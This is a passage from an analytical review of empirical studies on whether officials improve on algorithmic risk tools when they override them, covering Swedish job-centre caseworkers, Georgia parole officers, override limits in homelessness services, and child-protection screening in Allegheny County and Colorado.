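The tool that the caseworkers failed to beat was not very accurate. By the agency's own count, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Its training data was poor. When the agency checked case files by hand, it found that 20 to 25% of them mentioned a job or course of study missing from the register used to train the algorithm. Rambjer estimates that choosing people with the tool raised employment among those searching alone by 1.8 percentage points compared with choosing them by lottery. The caseworkers' choices raised it by only 0.5 points, so their overrides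 lost most of the tool's benefit.

The agency had already given up some of the algorithm's potential benefit by not applying its ranking directly. It used cutoffs that rose with time out of work, which shifted programmes towards people who had been unemployed for longer. The unadjusted ranking would have beaten the caseworkers by 2.2 points. About 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool as the agency used it, but only about 5% beat the unadjusted ranking. The successful caseworkers had similar pay and experience to the others but overrode the tool slightly less often.

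A caseworker might have a good reason to depart from the tool's ranking, because the people most likely to stay unemployed are not always the ones a programme helps most. Rambjer expresses this in a formula for the value of giving somebody a place:

value = α × chance of staying unemployed without help + (1 − α) × increase in the chance of finding work

The weight α is the priority the agency gives to helping those at greatest risk over getting as many people as possible into work. Suppose one jobseeker has a 30% chance of finding work without a programme and 35% with one, while another has a 50% chance without and 70% with. If there is only one place, the tool would give it to the first jobseeker, who is at greater risk. Under the formula, the second should get it if α is below about 0.43. A caseworker who overrides the tool to help the second jobseeker may therefore be right, but Rambjer's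 first measure would count the override against them. The Swedish government has asked the agency both to prioritise those at risk of long-term unemployment and to improve matching in the labour market, so the government has not settled on a value for α.

If caseworkers had been making this trade successfully, more people would have found work overall. Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to meet caseworkers who override often with jobseekers who met caseworkers who rarely do. Going from no overrides to the average override rate lowered full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points and earnings by around 3%. People on a programme often have less time to look for work, so putting more people on programmes could cause a temporary drop like this. But Rambjer attributes most of the drop to which people the caseworkers chose, not to how many.

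The evidence is weaker over a longer period. After twelve months, the estimated effect on employment was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Rambjer could follow fewer than half of the cases for that long. Training may take more than a year to improve employment. Rambjer also tried to separate overrides that put people into programmes from those that kept them out, but the estimates were too imprecise to show which kind caused the harm.

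### The reasons caseworkers gave

Caseworkers had to record a reason when they moved someone out of job search assistance. Rambjer read and classified these reasons, most of them free text, and compared the job-finding rate of people left to search alone with an estimated average of 55.6% for all jobseekers.

| Reason for leaving the person to search alone | Cases | Employment compared with the average |
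|---|---|---|
| Already working, or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already getting help from an organisation funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

Officials made most of these overrides to apply eligibility rules, not to out-predict the algorithm. Under the agency's guidelines, people are ineligible for programmes if they sit on a company board, already receive help from one of these organisations, or have a job starting within 90 days. These three reasons account for roughly two-thirds of the moves from job search assistance to searching alone. An official who follows the guidelines and turns away a company director has arguably made the right decision, but a study based on employment will count it as a mistake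 if the director is still out of work six months later.

Jobseekers who declined a programme had the worst outcomes. Caseworkers are supposed to consider a jobseeker's wishes, but they can insist on a programme and refer anyone who refuses for a possible sanction. Deferring to the jobseeker may be humane, or just the easiest way to end an awkward meeting, but the people it left without help were unlikely to find work on their own.

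When caseworkers predicted who would find work, they were reasonably accurate. The 502 people they thought had a good chance found work more often than average, even though the algorithm had flagged them as needing help. Rambjer infers that bad predictions can't explain the whole shortfall. The evidence is only suggestive, because few caseworkers gave a good chance of finding work as their reason. Those who did may have been unusually good judges, and having to justify the decision may also have made them more careful.

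As a group, the people in the table found work about 4.5 percentage points more often than average. The harm may therefore come mainly from overrides that caseworkers did not have to explain. These include the 10,953 cases in which the tool recommended searching alone and the caseworker chose intensive support. They make up more than 60% of the overrides counted in the 13.5% rate, and nobody knows why caseworkers made them.

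### Natives and immigrants

The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Immigrants had a lower chance of finding work, but Rambjer still finds a gap of about 7 points after adjusting for this. Caseworkers narrowed the raw gap to 2.6 points, mostly by adding natives, and placed 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives in programmes. They overrode 18% of recommendations for immigrants and 12% for natives, but they added nearly as many immigrants to programmes as they removed.

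Rambjer considers this fairer, reasoning that programmes are a benefit the algorithm was withholding from natives. That is debatable if the programmes don't help the people caseworkers choose for them. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered natives' employment within six months by about 1.6 percentage points. For immigrants the estimated drop was 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Rambjer concludes that overrides hurt natives and left immigrants unaffected, but the estimate for immigrants is so uncertain that the true effect could be as large as the one for natives.

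Caseworkers made the system less fair in two respects. They added more men than women to programmes, which introduced a bias against women, and they widened the algorithm's existing gap between younger and older jobseekers.

### Doubts about the Swedish result

Rambjer had to infer many of the caseworkers' decisions, because the agency's data contain no single record of them. Unless there was a recorded reason or a referral to a local office, Rambjer counted anyone who started a programme within three months as having been put on one, and everyone else as searching alone. If a caseworker accepts a recommendation for intensive support but the jobseeker finds work before the course begins, the data will show an override that never happened. The same error occurs if a caseworker agrees that somebody should search alone and a colleague offers that person a course two months later.

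Both mistakes probably make the caseworkers look better, because they add successful jobseekers to the group searching alone and remove unsuccessful ones. They are therefore unlikely to have created the 1.3-point gap, but this isn't certain because the estimate for the algorithm comes from the same records. The mistakes also make the override rate of 13.5% less certain than it looks.

The extrapolation raises a more serious doubt. Caseworkers left between 71% and 97% of people to search alone, so Rambjer, like the economists who studied bail, has to extrapolate to 100%. The alternative is to assume the best or the worst about everyone who went into a programme. When Rambjer did this, the resulting range included both the caseworkers' result and the estimate for the algorithm. Rambjer still concludes that caseworkers did not target help better than the tool, which is hard to reconcile with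 that range. The finding that overrides reduced total employment also suggests this, and it does not depend on the extrapolation.

The study is also a working paper, dated October 2025. At one point the text describes caseworkers as doing 0.5 points worse than a lottery, but the accompanying table shows them doing 0.5 points better. The table is probably right, because it also shows 71% of caseworkers beating the lottery. Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, published their bail study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

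The agency replaced the tool in April 2023. By the agency's count, the new version classifies 74.9% of outcomes correctly. It also lists the factors that most influenced each prediction, and caseworkers may now override it in any direction without a committee's approval. A more accurate tool leaves fewer errors to correct, so overrides made with the same skill as in 2022 would now do more harm. But caseworkers who can see why the tool made a recommendation may be better at spotting its errors, and the 2022 data can't show which effect is larger.

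### Parole officers in Georgia

In the bail and job-centre studies, most officials did worse than the tool. Assamidanov and Powell (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion about parole officers in *Striking a Balance*, but they address a different question. They studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each parolee from 1 to 10. Scores up to 5 meant standard supervision, 6 to 8 high supervision, and 9 or 10 specialised supervision. Officers could choose a stricter or more lenient level. Powell works for the state agency that supervises parolees and supplied much of the data.

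The comparison uses 8,352 parolees whose scores were close to a boundary between two levels. Officers overrode the recommendation in 26% of these cases, about twice the Swedish average, though one would expect the most disagreement in borderline cases.

| Officer's decision | Cases | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
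| Chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

Parolees whose officers set stricter supervision than recommended had more arrests for violence than those whose officers followed the recommendation, but fewer for drugs and property offences. They had also spent longer in prison, so the raw figures for the two groups are not directly comparable. Assamidanov and Powell therefore rely on what they describe as random assignment of officers to parolees. They conclude that stricter overrides reduced reoffending, and that lenient ones saved resources without significantly affecting it. These conclusions depend on Georgia having assigned officers at random, which they acknowledge parole agencies often do not do.

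Even if the assignment was random, the result does not show that officers knew whom to supervise more closely. Closer supervision may reduce reoffending for nearly everyone. If so, an officer who chose parolees at random for closer supervision would get the same result, and the agency could do equally well by lowering its score cutoffs. To show that officers' judgment helps, a study would have to compare the people they chose with others who got the same extra supervision because of their score.

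Reoffending rates can't show whether the officer's level predicts reoffending better than the algorithm's when an override also changes how closely the officer watches the person. Officers who made stricter overrides treated parolees as more dangerous than their scores implied, and police arrested fewer of these parolees. That could mean the officers overestimated the risk, but it is also what Assamidanov and Powell would expect if supervision worked.

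The finding on lenient overrides also needs caution, because a study of only 941 cases could easily miss a small increase in reoffending. If there was no increase, these overrides freed officers' time without harming the public, which is what an agency would want.

### Limiting the number of overrides

If most officials make things worse when they override, an agency might consider allowing fewer overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides. Their example is homelessness services, where the standard rule gives a scarce place in transitional housing to the most vulnerable household, even though another household would sometimes benefit more. The caseworker can override the rule only K times in T decisions.

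A caseworker with a limited number of overrides should use one only if the gain exceeds the expected gain from saving it for later. Suppose an override would gain nothing in half of all cases, 2 units of welfare in a quarter, and 10 units in a quarter. If the caseworker has one override left and two cases to go, saving it for the last case gains 3 units on average (half of 0, plus a quarter of 2, plus a quarter of 10), so the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 now but take a gain of 10. With three cases to go, saving it gains 4.75 units on average. The caseworker should therefore be choosier when more cases remain.

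How often a caseworker should override depends on how unequal the gains are, not on their overall size. If every gain were ten times as large, the value of waiting would grow by the same factor, and the decisions would be the same. When a few cases offer enormous gains, such as keeping a family out of immediate danger, the caseworker should save overrides for them, but there is little reason to wait if the gains are all fairly similar.

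Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out and freed up places. They also overrode more on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The model predicts this if gains are fairly similar, but the researchers note that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. The overrides in this study are departures from a rule that the researchers reconstructed from past decisions, so they do not show how staff respond to a recommendation on a screen.

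Neither the model nor the St. Louis data show that an agency should impose a limit. In the model, the caseworker always knows how much good an override would do, and a limit can only reduce total welfare. The argument for a limit depends on the possibility that caseworkers misjudge that benefit, as most of the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers seem to have done.

The effect of a limit on overrides therefore depends on how well staff choose which recommendations to override. With the earlier tool, which is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, staff who make 50 overrides at random raise errors to about 140, and a limit of 25 would keep errors to about 120. Staff who make 30 corrective and 20 harmful overrides reduce errors to 90. If a limit of 25 led these staff to drop overrides regardless of quality, errors would rise to 95. If they instead kept the 25 they were surest of, and 22 of those were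 corrective, errors would fall to 81. No study described here tests whether officials' confidence is a good enough guide to which overrides to keep.

Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled officials and constraining the least skilled. An agency would first have to identify both groups. The average Swedish caseworker in Rambjer's data made about 147 decisions and left about 128 people to search alone. With so few people, luck alone would typically move the employment rate by about four percentage points in either direction, three times the average gap between caseworkers and the algorithm. An agency that restricted everyone with a poor record after one year would restrict many caseworkers who had just been unlucky.

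## A natural test: wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

The bail judges and Swedish caseworkers overrode tools that were working as designed. At a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave staff wrong risk scores for more than a year. Researchers later compared those scores with the ones staff should have seen, to find out whether staff decided differently when the tool was wrong. Green acknowledges their study as the exception in his case against human oversight.

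### How the hotline decides

Hotline staff take reports of possible neglect or abuse and decide whether to send a social worker to investigate the family. They can look up county records on everyone involved, such as earlier child-protection cases, criminal history and use of public mental health services, but they contain hundreds of items. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a risk score from 1 to 20.

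*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) explains that the tool predicts the chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years if it investigates, and the chance that somebody will report the child again within two years if it doesn't. Every child gets a score for each prediction, and staff see only the highest of all these scores. If one child scores 15 for removal and 1 for a new report, and a sibling scores 3 and 10, the screen shows 15.

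If any child's removal score (which the county calls the placement score) is 18 or more, the screen shows a flag that makes an investigation mandatory. Staff can then drop the case only if a supervisor approves. In the tool's first version, no similar rule applied to low scores.

A caseworker takes the call and recommends what to do, and a supervisor makes the final decision. According to Cheng and colleagues, caseworkers make their recommendation before they run the tool, but according to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the score comes before the recommendation. The order matters because the score can't influence a recommendation already made. Either way, the supervisor sees the score before deciding.

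### The fault and the test

Some of the tool's queries of family records wrongly returned zero, so it could score a parent with several earlier reports as if there were none. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could open the same records and see the correct information. The recalculated scores also differ from the originals because records change as a case develops. For example, the county may later identify a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

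De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, first analysed the decisions. Their data cover 11,802 referrals, as the county calls reports to the hotline, from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out referrals without a score, referrals about families already under investigation, and those that the law required the county to investigate, such as allegations of sexual abuse. The same researchers later used regression analysis in a working paper with nearly the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which covers 10,946 referrals after the tool's introduction and 12,680 before it. Their counts show how common the errors were:

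| Score on the screen | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. But even a small error could push a family's score below the cutoff for the mandatory flag. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the flag, 1,958 (69%) did not. Only 41 referrals carried the flag by mistake.

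Suppose staff see a score of 12 for two groups of families. The score is correct for the first group, but the second group should have scored 17. Staff who relied on the score alone would investigate both groups equally often. If staff investigate the second group more often, they must be using information that the faulty score left out.

The exact date the fault ended is unclear. Cheng and colleagues treat the displayed scores as correct after December 2017, but Cheng and Chouldechova say the county fixed the fault in February 2019.

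### When the score was too low

Staff investigated families much more often when the tool had underestimated their risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues report these figures for referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15:

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Staff investigated | Investigated families the county then accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | Around 30% | 15% |

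Staff investigated the highest-risk referrals, those that should have carried the mandatory flag, at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Cheng and Chouldechova found the same pattern in 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. Among referrals with the same displayed score, staff were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low than if it was correct. The difference fell to 12 points after adjusting for the supervisor, the month and details of the referral, such as the children's ages and the allegations. So staff were responding partly to facts the researchers could also see, and partly to something else, perhaps in the older records or in what the caller said.

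The fault did not affect families at random, however, because a faulty query could not erase history from a family that had none. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the case's characteristics. They then compared referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the caseworker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct.

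That is more than one would expect if staff had only corrected for the error, because they would then have investigated both groups equally often. The affected families were probably at higher risk than even the correct score indicated. After an investigation, the county was also more likely to offer them services or reopen an old case.

This makes it hard to tell how much the wrong scores influenced staff. Suppose staff would have investigated 80% of these riskier families had they seen the correct scores, but investigated only 70% because the scores were too low. Suppose they also investigated 60% of the families whose scores were accurate. A researcher comparing 70% with 60% might conclude that staff had overcome the fault, even though the low scores caused them to miss one in eight of the riskier families they would otherwise have investigated. The study shows that staff did not follow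 the scores blindly, but it can't rule out that low scores led them to skip some investigations.

Staff did not ignore the tool either. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among referrals that should have carried the mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff investigated these referrals equally often whether or not the fault had hidden the flag. They suggest this could be because most of these referrals still had fairly high scores, or because having the tool made staff pay more attention to a family's history. If the second explanation is right, part of the tool's effect did not depend on its scores being correct.

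### When the score was too high

There is much less evidence that staff noticed scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, at the same displayed score, staff investigated families with overestimated scores only about 4 percentage points less often than families with correct scores. They suggest that staff may find overestimates harder to detect, or may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. The records may also have helped less with overestimates, because a caseworker can find an earlier report that the tool missed, but no single entry shows that a score is too high.

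The mandatory flag is the clearest case of a recommendation that staff could override. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they overrode 34% of flags overall and 43% of the mistaken ones. The higher rate for mistaken flags suggests good judgement, but the evidence is weak because there were very few such cases. If the study had about 41 mistaken flags, as in the later paper, the margin of error on the 43% is roughly 15 points either way.

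The later paper compares the 41 cases with similar ones that had no flag. The odds of an investigation were more than twice as high with a mistaken flag. Investigations of these families were also less likely to lead to services or a reopened case, which suggests that some were unnecessary. Fogliato and colleagues call this a slight tendency towards automation bias. Neither result is statistically significant at the paper's 1% threshold.

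The two comparisons are compatible, because staff may have overridden mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still have investigated some families only because of the flag. Automation bias may be the wrong name for this, since some caseworkers may have doubted the flag but not wanted to ask for approval.

### Did the corrections make children safer?

After the county introduced the tool, it accepted 21% of investigated families for services, up from 18%, and it often accepted those whose scores had been too low. Staff therefore seem to have chosen to investigate families who needed attention. But acceptance reflects a social worker's judgement after visiting the family, not whether a child came to harm. There is also no such judgement for families that staff did not investigate (the selective labels problem).

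Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince evaluated the tool for the county in 2019. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, they found that decisions to investigate became more accurate after the tool was introduced, while decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The children the hotline could most easily fail are among those whose cases it decides not to investigate.

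De-Arteaga and colleagues also define a wrong score narrowly, as one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right inputs. But the recalculated score is still only a prediction, and it will sometimes be wrong about the child. So the study shows that staff could make up for information the tool lacked when they had it in front of them. The bail judges and Swedish caseworkers had the harder task of improving on an algorithm that already had its data, and most of them failed.

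De-Arteaga and colleagues think the hotline's working conditions helped. Staff had the original records, time to read them and, in many cases, experience of deciding without a score. The tool showed no reasons for its score. If it had listed its inputs, a caseworker might have noticed the false zeros and reported the fault. But staff might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the records and so missed more errors.

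### How often staff disagree with the tool

Allegheny County has reportedly put the share of cases in which staff disagree with the tool at about a third. The published studies give several figures that one could compare with this:

| Study | What counts as disagreement | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Dropping a case that showed the mandatory flag | August 2016 to December 2017 | 34% |
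| Cheng and Chouldechova | Dropping a case that showed the mandatory flag | December 2016 to July 2018 | 37% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Dropping a case that should have shown the flag | August 2016 to December 2017 | 23% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Dropping a child whom the tool labelled mandatory | August 2016 to May 2018 | 21% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Departing from a rule of investigating at 15 or more | August 2016 to May 2018 | About 36% |

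The last figure follows from the study's totals for Black and white children. It is closest to what the county seems to mean, because it covers all scores and both directions of disagreement. A third is therefore plausible, but these figures don't confirm it. The researchers chose the cutoff of 15 based on where the tool's "high risk" band begins. They also used recalculated scores that staff often had not seen, so some of the 36% may be cases in which staff followed the score on their screen.

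The 21% figure has the same weakness if it also relies on recalculated scores, since the fault hid most of the flags. The studies also used differently prepared data. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff investigated about 45% of referrals after the tool's introduction, while Fogliato and colleagues report 57%. Still, by any of these figures, Allegheny staff disagreed with their tool far more often than the Spanish and Polish officials reportedly did.

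### Racial gaps with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues compared the real decisions with a rule of investigating every child scoring 15 or more, to see what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison but used the faulty scores shown on the screen, and set the cutoff so that the tool would select as many referrals for investigation as staff did.

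| Study | Who decided | Black children investigated | White or other children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tool alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Staff, before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
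| Fogliato and colleagues | Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Both studies find that the gap would have been wider without staff. Cheng and colleagues find a larger difference, partly because their cutoff gives the second-widest gap of any between 10 and 20. But staff produced a smaller gap than the tool at every cutoff tested. The fault may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. Cheng and Chouldechova found that white families were more likely to have scores that were too high, so the faulty scores would understate the gap a working tool would produce.

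Staff also narrowed the gap in investigation rates between poorer and other neighbourhoods. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that following the tool alone would have meant investigating 65% of referrals from areas where at least a fifth of households were poor, and 54% of referrals from other areas. Staff using the tool investigated 58% and 57%, respectively.

Some overrides widened the racial gap. Out of every 100 Black children, staff dropped about 22 who would have been investigated under the tool's recommendations and added 13 who would not. Out of every 100 white children, they dropped about 18 and added about 19.5 (the article's text says 29.5, but its totals imply the lower figure). Staff deliberately trying to equalise investigation rates would have had no reason to add Black children or drop white ones.

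Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Nine of the thirteen said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. For example, one family that had used public mental health services more than 50 times got the maximum score of 20. The caseworker wanted to drop the case because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Another case scored only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the case combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy report and dental problems.

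Black families in the county have more recorded contact with public services, so staff who discount those records will narrow the racial gap even if they never think about race. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". But five caseworkers said they did consider race, to allow for bias in who gets reported. These explanations fit the figures but don't prove what caused them. The interviews took place three years after the decisions, and the researchers showed staff the racial figures before asking for their views.

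A smaller gap does not mean that the overrides corrected errors. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool was better than staff at predicting removals and new reports, the outcomes it was built to predict. They argue that staff had other aims, especially protecting a child's immediate safety. Their accuracy estimate is also imperfect, because an investigation can itself change whether the county removes a child or somebody reports the family again. If Black children in the county really were at greater risk, some of the tool's wider gap would be justified, and narrowing it could leave children unprotected. If the gap instead reflected biased reporting, narrowing it would spare families needless investigations.

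Cheng and Chouldechova warn against inferring staff behaviour from such totals. While the fault lasted, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child than one about a white child with the same displayed score. This difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for whether the score was too high, too low or correct, but an analyst who didn't know about the fault might take it as evidence that staff were harsher on Black families. After the fix, the unadjusted difference was 5.5 points, which was also not statistically significant once they adjusted for the details of the referral.

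Fogliato and colleagues disagree. They find that, at any level of risk, the odds of an investigation were about 1.5 times as high for Black children, both before and after the tool was introduced. Their result may differ because they adjusted for fewer details. But adjusting for more is not always better. If neighbours and teachers are quicker to make certain allegations about Black families, adjusting for the allegation hides the effect of their bias. So the totals are still the right measure of how many families each policy would reach, though they don't measure whether staff treat similar families alike.

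### Experience

Cheng and Chouldechova also compared caseworkers with different levels of experience, using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. Eleven caseworkers were senior, meaning they had regularly worked at the hotline before the tool arrived, and 16 were junior, meaning they had started afterwards. The other 49 were temporary or handled few cases. At an average score of about 13, referrals handled by junior caseworkers were about 6 percentage points less likely to lead to an investigation than similar ones handled by senior caseworkers.

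Junior caseworkers' decisions also followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for junior caseworkers and 0.8 for senior ones. This could mean that people who learned the job with the tool rely on it more. But temporary staff resembled the senior caseworkers, which experience alone doesn't explain. Supervisors also told the researchers they sometimes gave senior caseworkers the more complex cases.

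Experience made no clear difference to how well staff coped with the fault. In referrals without a mandatory flag, investigations were more likely when the score was too low, by about 14 percentage points for senior caseworkers, 15 for junior ones and 14 for temporary staff. This suggests that staff don't need to have worked without the tool to correct it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because supervisors made the final decisions and may have caught errors that junior caseworkers missed.

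### Changes to the tool

The county replaced the first version of the tool in November 2018, so most of the evidence concerns a version no longer in use. The second version, which was still in use when Cheng and colleagues published their study in 2022, stopped using public assistance records and started using birth records. It also added a rule that staff drop the cases of the lowest-risk families unless a supervisor agrees to an investigation.

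That rule could weaken the kind of correction with the strongest evidence. When the fault made scores too low in 2016 and 2017, staff could investigate without overriding any default. A caseworker who spots the same error today may first have to persuade a supervisor. Some are willing to try, as the researchers saw in 2021 when a caseworker handled a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool recommended dropping the case, but the caseworker decided to seek an investigation because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

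## Randomised trials in working agencies

The software fault in Allegheny County affected some families more than others, so researchers had to adjust for differences between them. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning recommendations to cases at random. But most trials in public agencies compare officials who have a tool with officials who don't, so they show whether the tool helps but not whether officials' overrides help.

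### The Colorado trial

One of the largest trials took place in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. In *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports to the county's child-protection agency. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and agreed which families to investigate. The teams could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly selected group of families, but not for the others. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

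The score reflects the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. That chance is under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The tool relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not use the new report. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require them to. Teams wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of decisions where it was available, and may have looked at it in others.

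The agency investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool. But children whose scores were available went on to have fewer of the hospital visits that researchers associate with abuse and neglect. The confidence intervals below are based on Grimon and Mills's published standard errors.

| Hospital visits, from 30 days after the report | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
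|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | −43% to +2% |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | −28% to +3% |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | −36% to +13% |
| Visits related to substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | −88% to +2% |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | −82% to +12% |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 0.012 | −16% | −71% to +40% |

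All six estimates point to less harm, but all their intervals include no effect. The figure for injuries has also changed between versions. Grimon and Mills reported a fall of 29% in January 2025 and in another version that already covered 4,681 children.

The evidence is somewhat stronger when the six outcomes are combined into one index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.099). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them. Other ways of combining them give similar results, although the simplest, a count of separate visits, fell by 13%, which is only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, but this was not a planned comparison and the worst 1% is only about 47 children.

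One check suggests that the score itself mattered. For 11% of the children who should have had a score, the tool was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up. These children did about as well as those in the group without the tool.

The study is part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool, which is a reason to want a replication. However, the hospital records come from outside the agency, so staff could not have adjusted them to make the tool look better.

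### What staff did with the score

Teams investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, whether or not they could see the scores. The law explains part of this. Teams must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and they should not investigate a family with a long history if the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. The agency had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

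The tool did not recommend a decision, so the trial has no override rate of its own, but we can treat the score as a recommendation to investigate the 30% of children at highest risk. If staff investigated 30% of children without regard to the score, they would leave out 70% of the children the tool picked and investigate 30% of those it did not, overriding 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of recommendations. By this measure, Colorado staff disagreed with their tool even more often than Allegheny staff did, yet having it seems to have helped them.

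Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new. With the tool, discussion notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words that place events in time, such as "prior" and "new". The fall in harm also came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those with notes that expressed uncertainty.

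Staff also seem to have chosen better which families not to investigate. Among children in those families, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, although the confidence interval runs from 0.125 lower to 0.005 higher. Investigations can't explain this difference, because neither group was investigated. When teams did decide to investigate, investigators found injuries on 6% of children without the tool and about 11% with it. Investigators did not normally see the scores, so the increase is probably not just because they looked harder.

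However, better choices may not explain the whole effect. Random assignment should give the two groups the same average risk at the start, so if the 70% of children who were not investigated were 0.06 standard deviations less at risk with the tool, the 30% who were investigated must have been 0.14 more at risk. Average harm across all the children could then have fallen by 0.05 only if investigations prevented all of that extra harm and a little more. The estimates are uncertain enough that this is possible, but this requirement is one reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller than 0.05.

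### Would the tool have done better alone?

No group in the trial followed the tool alone, because the legal grounds for an investigation do not always match a high score and the agency could not let the score decide. Grimon and Mills instead estimate two benchmarks for decisions made by the algorithm alone.

One benchmark is a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They apply it to the children in the group without the tool and compare the rule's choices with what staff did:

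| Staff's decision | Rule's decision | Harm assumed under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | The harm that occurred |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | The harm that occurred, as if losing the investigation made no difference |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | The harm that occurred, minus an assumed benefit, but never less than no hospital visits |

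The benefit of an investigation is unknown, so Grimon and Mills compare results under a range of assumed benefits. Staff with the tool did better than the rule if an investigation reduces harm by less than about one standard deviation. A reduction of one standard deviation is large, about twice the difference in harm between children the agency placed in foster care and those it did not. But the difference between staff and the rule was not statistically significant.

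The assumption in the third row clearly favours the rule, because some of the investigations it would cancel probably did some good. Grimon and Mills therefore call the result a best case for the algorithm. The assumption in the fourth row may favour the rule less. It gives every child the same benefit, although harm is concentrated in a few children, and the worst 1% score between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean. If an investigation instead prevented half of the harm a child would suffer, a child at 10 standard deviations would gain about 5, many times more than most of the benefits in the range. A rule that reached a few such children could do much better than the best-case result.

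The other benchmark tests whether staff should have relied a little more on the score, for example by investigating every child who scored 20. Children who scored 20 and were not investigated had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when staff couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 above it when they could. Grimon and Mills conclude that forcing staff to investigate top scorers might have helped without the tool but would add little with it.

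This is the closest the trial comes to measuring overrides. A team that sees a score of 20 and closes the case has clearly overridden the tool, and the children in these cases did about as well as the average child in the trial. But the result comes from a small part of the sample, and the improvement from 0.6 to 0.1 is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). The average also doesn't show how much harm an investigation would have prevented. If most of these children were fine but a few were badly hurt, some of the overrides could still have been serious mistakes.

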